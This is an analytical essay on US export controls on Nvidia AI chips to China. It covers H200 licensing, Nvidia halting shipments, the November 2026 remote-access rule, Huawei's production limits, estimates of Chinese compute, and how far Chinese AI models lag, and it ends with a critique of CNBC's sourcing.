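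In August China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A week later Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

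Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. Hong Kong is a convenient place to hold the chips because US export rules treat it as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it, and Beijing can keep chips there without admitting them to the mainland.

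The stockpile is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company later reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. In late 2026 sellers were asking 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to Reuters' source. The earlier price works out to roughly $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price $2.4 billion would pay for about 70,000 chips, or perhaps 100,000 if Nvidia charged less. This fits several deliveries of 10,000 chips, but 600,000 would have cost about $21 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold or the sources' figure is too high.

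Barringer's forecast of strong demand has held up well. The unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in a year, and buyers turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. Mainland sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States had not approved for China.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the US export rules, Reuters reported in October. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. Although these are orders rather than completed sales, they show how much business Kharpal's phrase about a ban on "any semiconductors" could obscure. Nvidia's sales to China of chips that fall below the US limits may be worth more than its licensed sales of more powerful chips.

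### Nvidia stops shipping

Huang resigned in the second week of November, after allegations that he had undisclosed ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, provides computing power that Chinese firms use remotely, and the US government is investigating whether it diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, became interim chief executive.

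On 17 November she told investors about the $2.4 billion of sales and said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. If the 25% tariff applied to the full selling price, the US government would receive $600 million. Nvidia's August forecast had assumed no licensed Hopper sales and so proved too cautious, but its new forecast made the same assumption. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported more broadly that the new forecast excluded Chinese data-centre revenue.

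Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia later confirmed that it had stopped despite holding US approvals, so a lack of licences was not the reason. Beijing's refusal to admit large volumes could explain the halt on its own, because there was little point in sending more chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong. The political risk of continuing had also risen sharply in the week before the announcement. Chen was right that Nvidia's window would close, but it closed within months, possibly for reasons in Washington. Kharpal's article focused on Beijing and did not consider those reasons.

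Meanwhile, on 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released a rule to restrict remote access. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently complained about the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

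The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule.

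The January policy on the H200 remained in place. On 20 November, a day after the House committee published its licensing figures, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed". BIS defended its approvals by citing the extra security conditions in the January rule.

Nvidia reinstated Huang before the end of the month. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. He also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the export controls, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

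Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, focused his criticism on smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tougher enforcement could address all of these without ending licensed H200 sales. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, criticised Nvidia's sales to China more generally and asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of national security. Her objection also applies to the licences. The committee has asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued them, to appear on 17 December, and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.

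## Whether the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up its self-reliance

Critics of smuggling and critics of licensed sales both assume that keeping Nvidia's chips from China holds Chinese AI back. Huang has long argued that it mainly helps Huawei. These are separate claims, and each can be checked against evidence.

The controls could slow Chinese AI because companies need many chips to train large models and serve a growing number of users. If the controls work, Chinese companies should be short of computing power, pay more for it or look for it abroad, and release models later than they otherwise would. But the controls could speed up self-reliance if companies that cannot count on Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on developing better chips. The controls also give the Chinese government a stronger reason to support domestic suppliers. In that case, Huawei's sales and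 output should grow faster than they would in an open market.

The controls can both slow Chinese AI and speed up its self-reliance, because the two effects happen at different speeds. A company that loses the H20 in April has fewer chips to buy in May, while a new chip design or memory factory takes years. The shortage also sends customers to Huawei, so proof of a shortage does not refute Huang. The disagreement is about how soon Chinese production can replace what the controls withhold, and how much a lead in AI is worth until then.

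### Huang's argument and Ren's reply

CNBC often presented the self-reliance argument in Huang's words. In June 2025 he told the network at a technology conference in Paris that if the United States stayed out of the Chinese market, "Huawei has got China covered", and everybody else too, according to Newsio's *Huawei ‘has got China covered’ if the U.S. doesn’t participate*. He also said that Nvidia's technology was "a generation ahead". That week Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that Huawei's single chip was still a generation behind and that the United States had "exaggerated Huawei's achievements".

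The two men therefore agreed about the chips. Huang's remark also fits his statement a month earlier that Huawei's products were "probably comparable" to the H200, which was a generation behind Nvidia's best. That comparison was generous to Huawei. Figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 77 per cent of the H100's, and the H200 has the same computing power as the H100.

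Huang and Ren both had motives for what they emphasized. Huang had told CNBC in May 2025 that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss", Fortune reported. Ren had reason to play down Huawei's progress because a strong Huawei might lead Washington to tighten the controls further.

Huawei's later statements are a better test of Huang's forecast. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China, based on the figures Huawei could count, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). But he also said that Huawei was selling everything it could make and still fell far short of domestic demand. He expected supply to catch up with demand in about 2029 worldwide and somewhat later in China. Huawei exported only very small quantities.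 Huang correctly predicted that Huawei would take the market, but he was wrong that it could meet the demand there. His claim in May 2026 that China had "all the chips they need", reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, is hard to reconcile with Xu's account.

There is good evidence that Huawei's business has grown. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, equal to the low end of CNBC's estimate for Nvidia's H20 sales in 2024. Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to over 370 customers by September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the company's next chip will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule.

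The software barrier may be falling as well. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit, said that new programming languages were reducing the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA platform and that leading laboratories cared less about it than they had two years earlier. He has an interest in saying so, and Huawei counted only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips.

It is less clear how much of this growth the controls caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) claims only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance, and it also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Still, US policy gave Xu an argument for self-reliance: China could not accept being sold a chip one day and refused it the next, as had happened with the H20.

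### How Tencent and Baidu coped

In May 2025, a month after the H20 requirement, CNBC reported how two large Chinese customers were coping with the US chip curbs. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had a "pretty strong stockpile" and enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, according to Newsio's *Chinese tech giants reveal how they’re dealing with U.S. chip curbs*. He said Tencent was getting good results from smaller groups of chips than American companies thought necessary. For its growing inference needs, he said, Tencent could use more efficient software, smaller models and chips available in China.

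Baidu emphasised its control of the whole chain, from cloud computing to models and applications, which let it lower running costs and get more from the GPUs it had. Dou Shen, the head of its cloud business, said domestic chips and software would form a foundation for long-term innovation.

These accounts support both arguments. The companies kept working, and their search for substitutes helped Chinese suppliers, but they also had to make up for chips they could not buy. Executives also have reason to sound calm on an earnings call. A Financial Times report from the same month, summarised in OODA Loop's *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, described dwindling Nvidia stocks and a "long and difficult" switch to Chinese chips. Caixin's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) reported that Tencent was directing its stockpile to businesses that earned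 revenue, such as advertising and games. Caixin interpreted this as a larger commitment to AI, but a company short of chips would also ration them this way.

Stockpiles delay the impact of export controls, so spring 2025 was too early to judge their effect. The price of H200 servers had risen threefold by late 2026, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than what companies told investors because it shows what buyers would pay.

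### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk, which favours stricter enforcement, tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use. It expressed the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents, median estimate |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
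| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The total could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models would need, came to nearly the same number. Without the chips abroad, the total is about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million. This is close to the estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. That estimate is based on customs records and domestic production data. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

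Advocates of controls can point out that companies would have little reason to smuggle chips, or to rent so many abroad, if they could buy them freely at home. But the same numbers show how poorly the controls keep computing power from Chinese companies. Over half of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count comes from chips that are smuggled or outside China, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is higher still, at 660,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk proposes making cloud companies identify their Chinese customers, so that the US government at least knows who is using the chips.

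ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use the chips abroad for large training runs, citing the delay over long distances. But the short delay between Malaysia and Beijing hardly affects training, because the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre. A better reason for doubt is that this computing power is spread over many sites, although some are large, such as the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The November 2026 US rule on remote access targets such facilities.

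### The limit on Huawei's output

The best reply to Huang is that Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so more customers cannot raise its output in the short term. They can only pay for expansion, which separate US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory slow down.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. These figures compare theoretical computing power, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the real gap wider.

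High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which about 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 have smuggled memory.

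So only about one in six of these chips has high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The difficulty is visible in Huawei's chips. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at about half of the H100's computing power on 8-bit numbers, which is less than ChinaTalk's figure for the older 910C. Huawei reduced the processor silicon from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with older equipment.

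Tom's Hardware rated the 950PR more highly, between the H100 and the H200. It also put the chip at 2.8 times the H20's performance, but that figure is for calculations on 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's older chips do not support natively. At 8 bits the 950PR has more than three times the H20's computing power but only 40 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so an H20 would still answer a single user faster.

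To compensate, Huawei links 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, but the system uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware. Connecting chips cannot make up for a shortage of them. Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training very large models within two years and considers clusters of about 200,000 chips suitable for this. Seven such clusters would need 1.4 million chips, almost all of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and half of that output is 950PRs, which are designed for inference.

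Since the start of 2026, however, part of the shortage has been Beijing's choice. By May, the US government had approved enough Nvidia and AMD chips to provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents if all of them had been H200s, which is as much as Huawei will make all year. China admitted only a small part of them. Huang can reasonably take this as a sign that customers who are cut off do not come back. But it also weakens his case for lifting the controls, because doing so would not necessarily reopen the market.

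### DeepSeek's V3

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 is the case that both sides cite most readily. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links, and used 2.788 million GPU hours. One GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so the calculation is simple:

- 2,788,000 GPU hours ÷ 2,048 chips = about 1,361 hours
- 1,361 hours ÷ 24 = about 57 days

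The training cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments and doesn't reflect what DeepSeek paid for the chips.

Critics of the controls see V3 as evidence that good engineering can make up for restricted hardware. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s by ChinaTalk's count, and DeepSeek needed fewer than 2 per cent of them. Hugging Face's article argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have since published.

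Advocates of the controls reply that the 2022 rule left the H800 with essentially all of the H100's computing power. Since V3 was trained on good chips, they argue, it is weak evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would manage without them.

The H20 allows a rough test of the stricter 2023 limits. It has about 15 per cent of the H800's computing power, so finishing the same training in 57 days would take about 13,700 H20s if they worked equally efficiently. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk thinks China bought. At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, the chips would cost $165 million to $205 million, a serious expense for a small laboratory but not for Alibaba or Tencent. The 2023 rule therefore made a model of V3's size more expensive to train, but still possible. The rule matters more for the models that Chinese laboratories now want to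 train, which Liao expects to have 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion.

### The gap between models

If the controls slow Chinese AI, its models should trail American ones, but most published measures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The open-weight leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

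Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI's general index shows open-weight models an average of four months behind since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The larger figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

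None of these numbers measures the effect of the controls. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet its open model was further behind than Kimi, so the gap depends on more than access to chips. The comparison also leaves out models that companies keep private. Xu made this point, saying that the leading American developers had more computing power and that perhaps only they knew how far they had got.

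A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. If Chinese models are three months behind, that could mean the controls achieve little, or that there would be no gap without them. Chinese companies also train models on chips they bought before the limits, smuggled in or rented abroad, so a model's current score partly reflects earlier rules. And a country with few chips can still train one excellent model, but it would have more trouble serving that model to hundreds of millions of people or running many experiments at once. A ranking of the best models doesn't measure either of those abilities.

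How much a gap matters depends on what the AI is used for. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Six months would give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before others could exploit them, but may not matter to a company that wants a cheap model to answer customers' questions.

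### Whom CNBC quotes

Kharpal's December 2025 article on the H200 relied on two market analysts, Shah and Barringer, and a consultant, Chen. It quoted no one who favoured keeping the chip from China. He did consult a policy researcher, Kotasthane, for his July article on the H20, but Kotasthane opposed limits on weaker chips.

The wider CNBC coverage follows a similar pattern. An April 2025 article, republished by NBC Miami as *U.S. chip controls will benefit China's Nvidia rivals like Huawei*, quoted three industry and equity analysts and Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, who said the controls had mainly hurt American companies and had a "marginal impact" on China's ability to develop leading models. The May article quoted Tencent, Baidu and an analyst at the research firm Gartner, and the June one quoted Huang and Ren. None of the three republished copies has a byline, so there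 is no basis for crediting the articles to Kharpal.

The evidence in Kharpal's reporting was more varied than the people he quoted. In the April article, Phelix Lee, an equity analyst at Morningstar, said that Huawei struggled to get enough chips from its manufacturers and that he was "very skeptical" its chips could soon replace the H20. Huawei's supply problem was central to the case for controls, and Epoch AI's estimates later supported Lee's account. The article also cited SemiAnalysis on how much of Huawei's Ascend chip came from abroad, including memory from South Korea and processors from TSMC. These foreign parts showed that enforcement was weak, but also that Huawei was much less self-reliant than its sales suggested.

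CNBC's business audience may explain its choice of sources. Investors want to know whether China will buy the chips and what Nvidia will earn, and market analysts study both questions. As a result, readers learn more about whether a sale will happen than about what the chips would let China do. Business outlets can still cover the latter. Fox Business, which also writes for investors, quoted Burnham's security objection to the H20 in July 2025.
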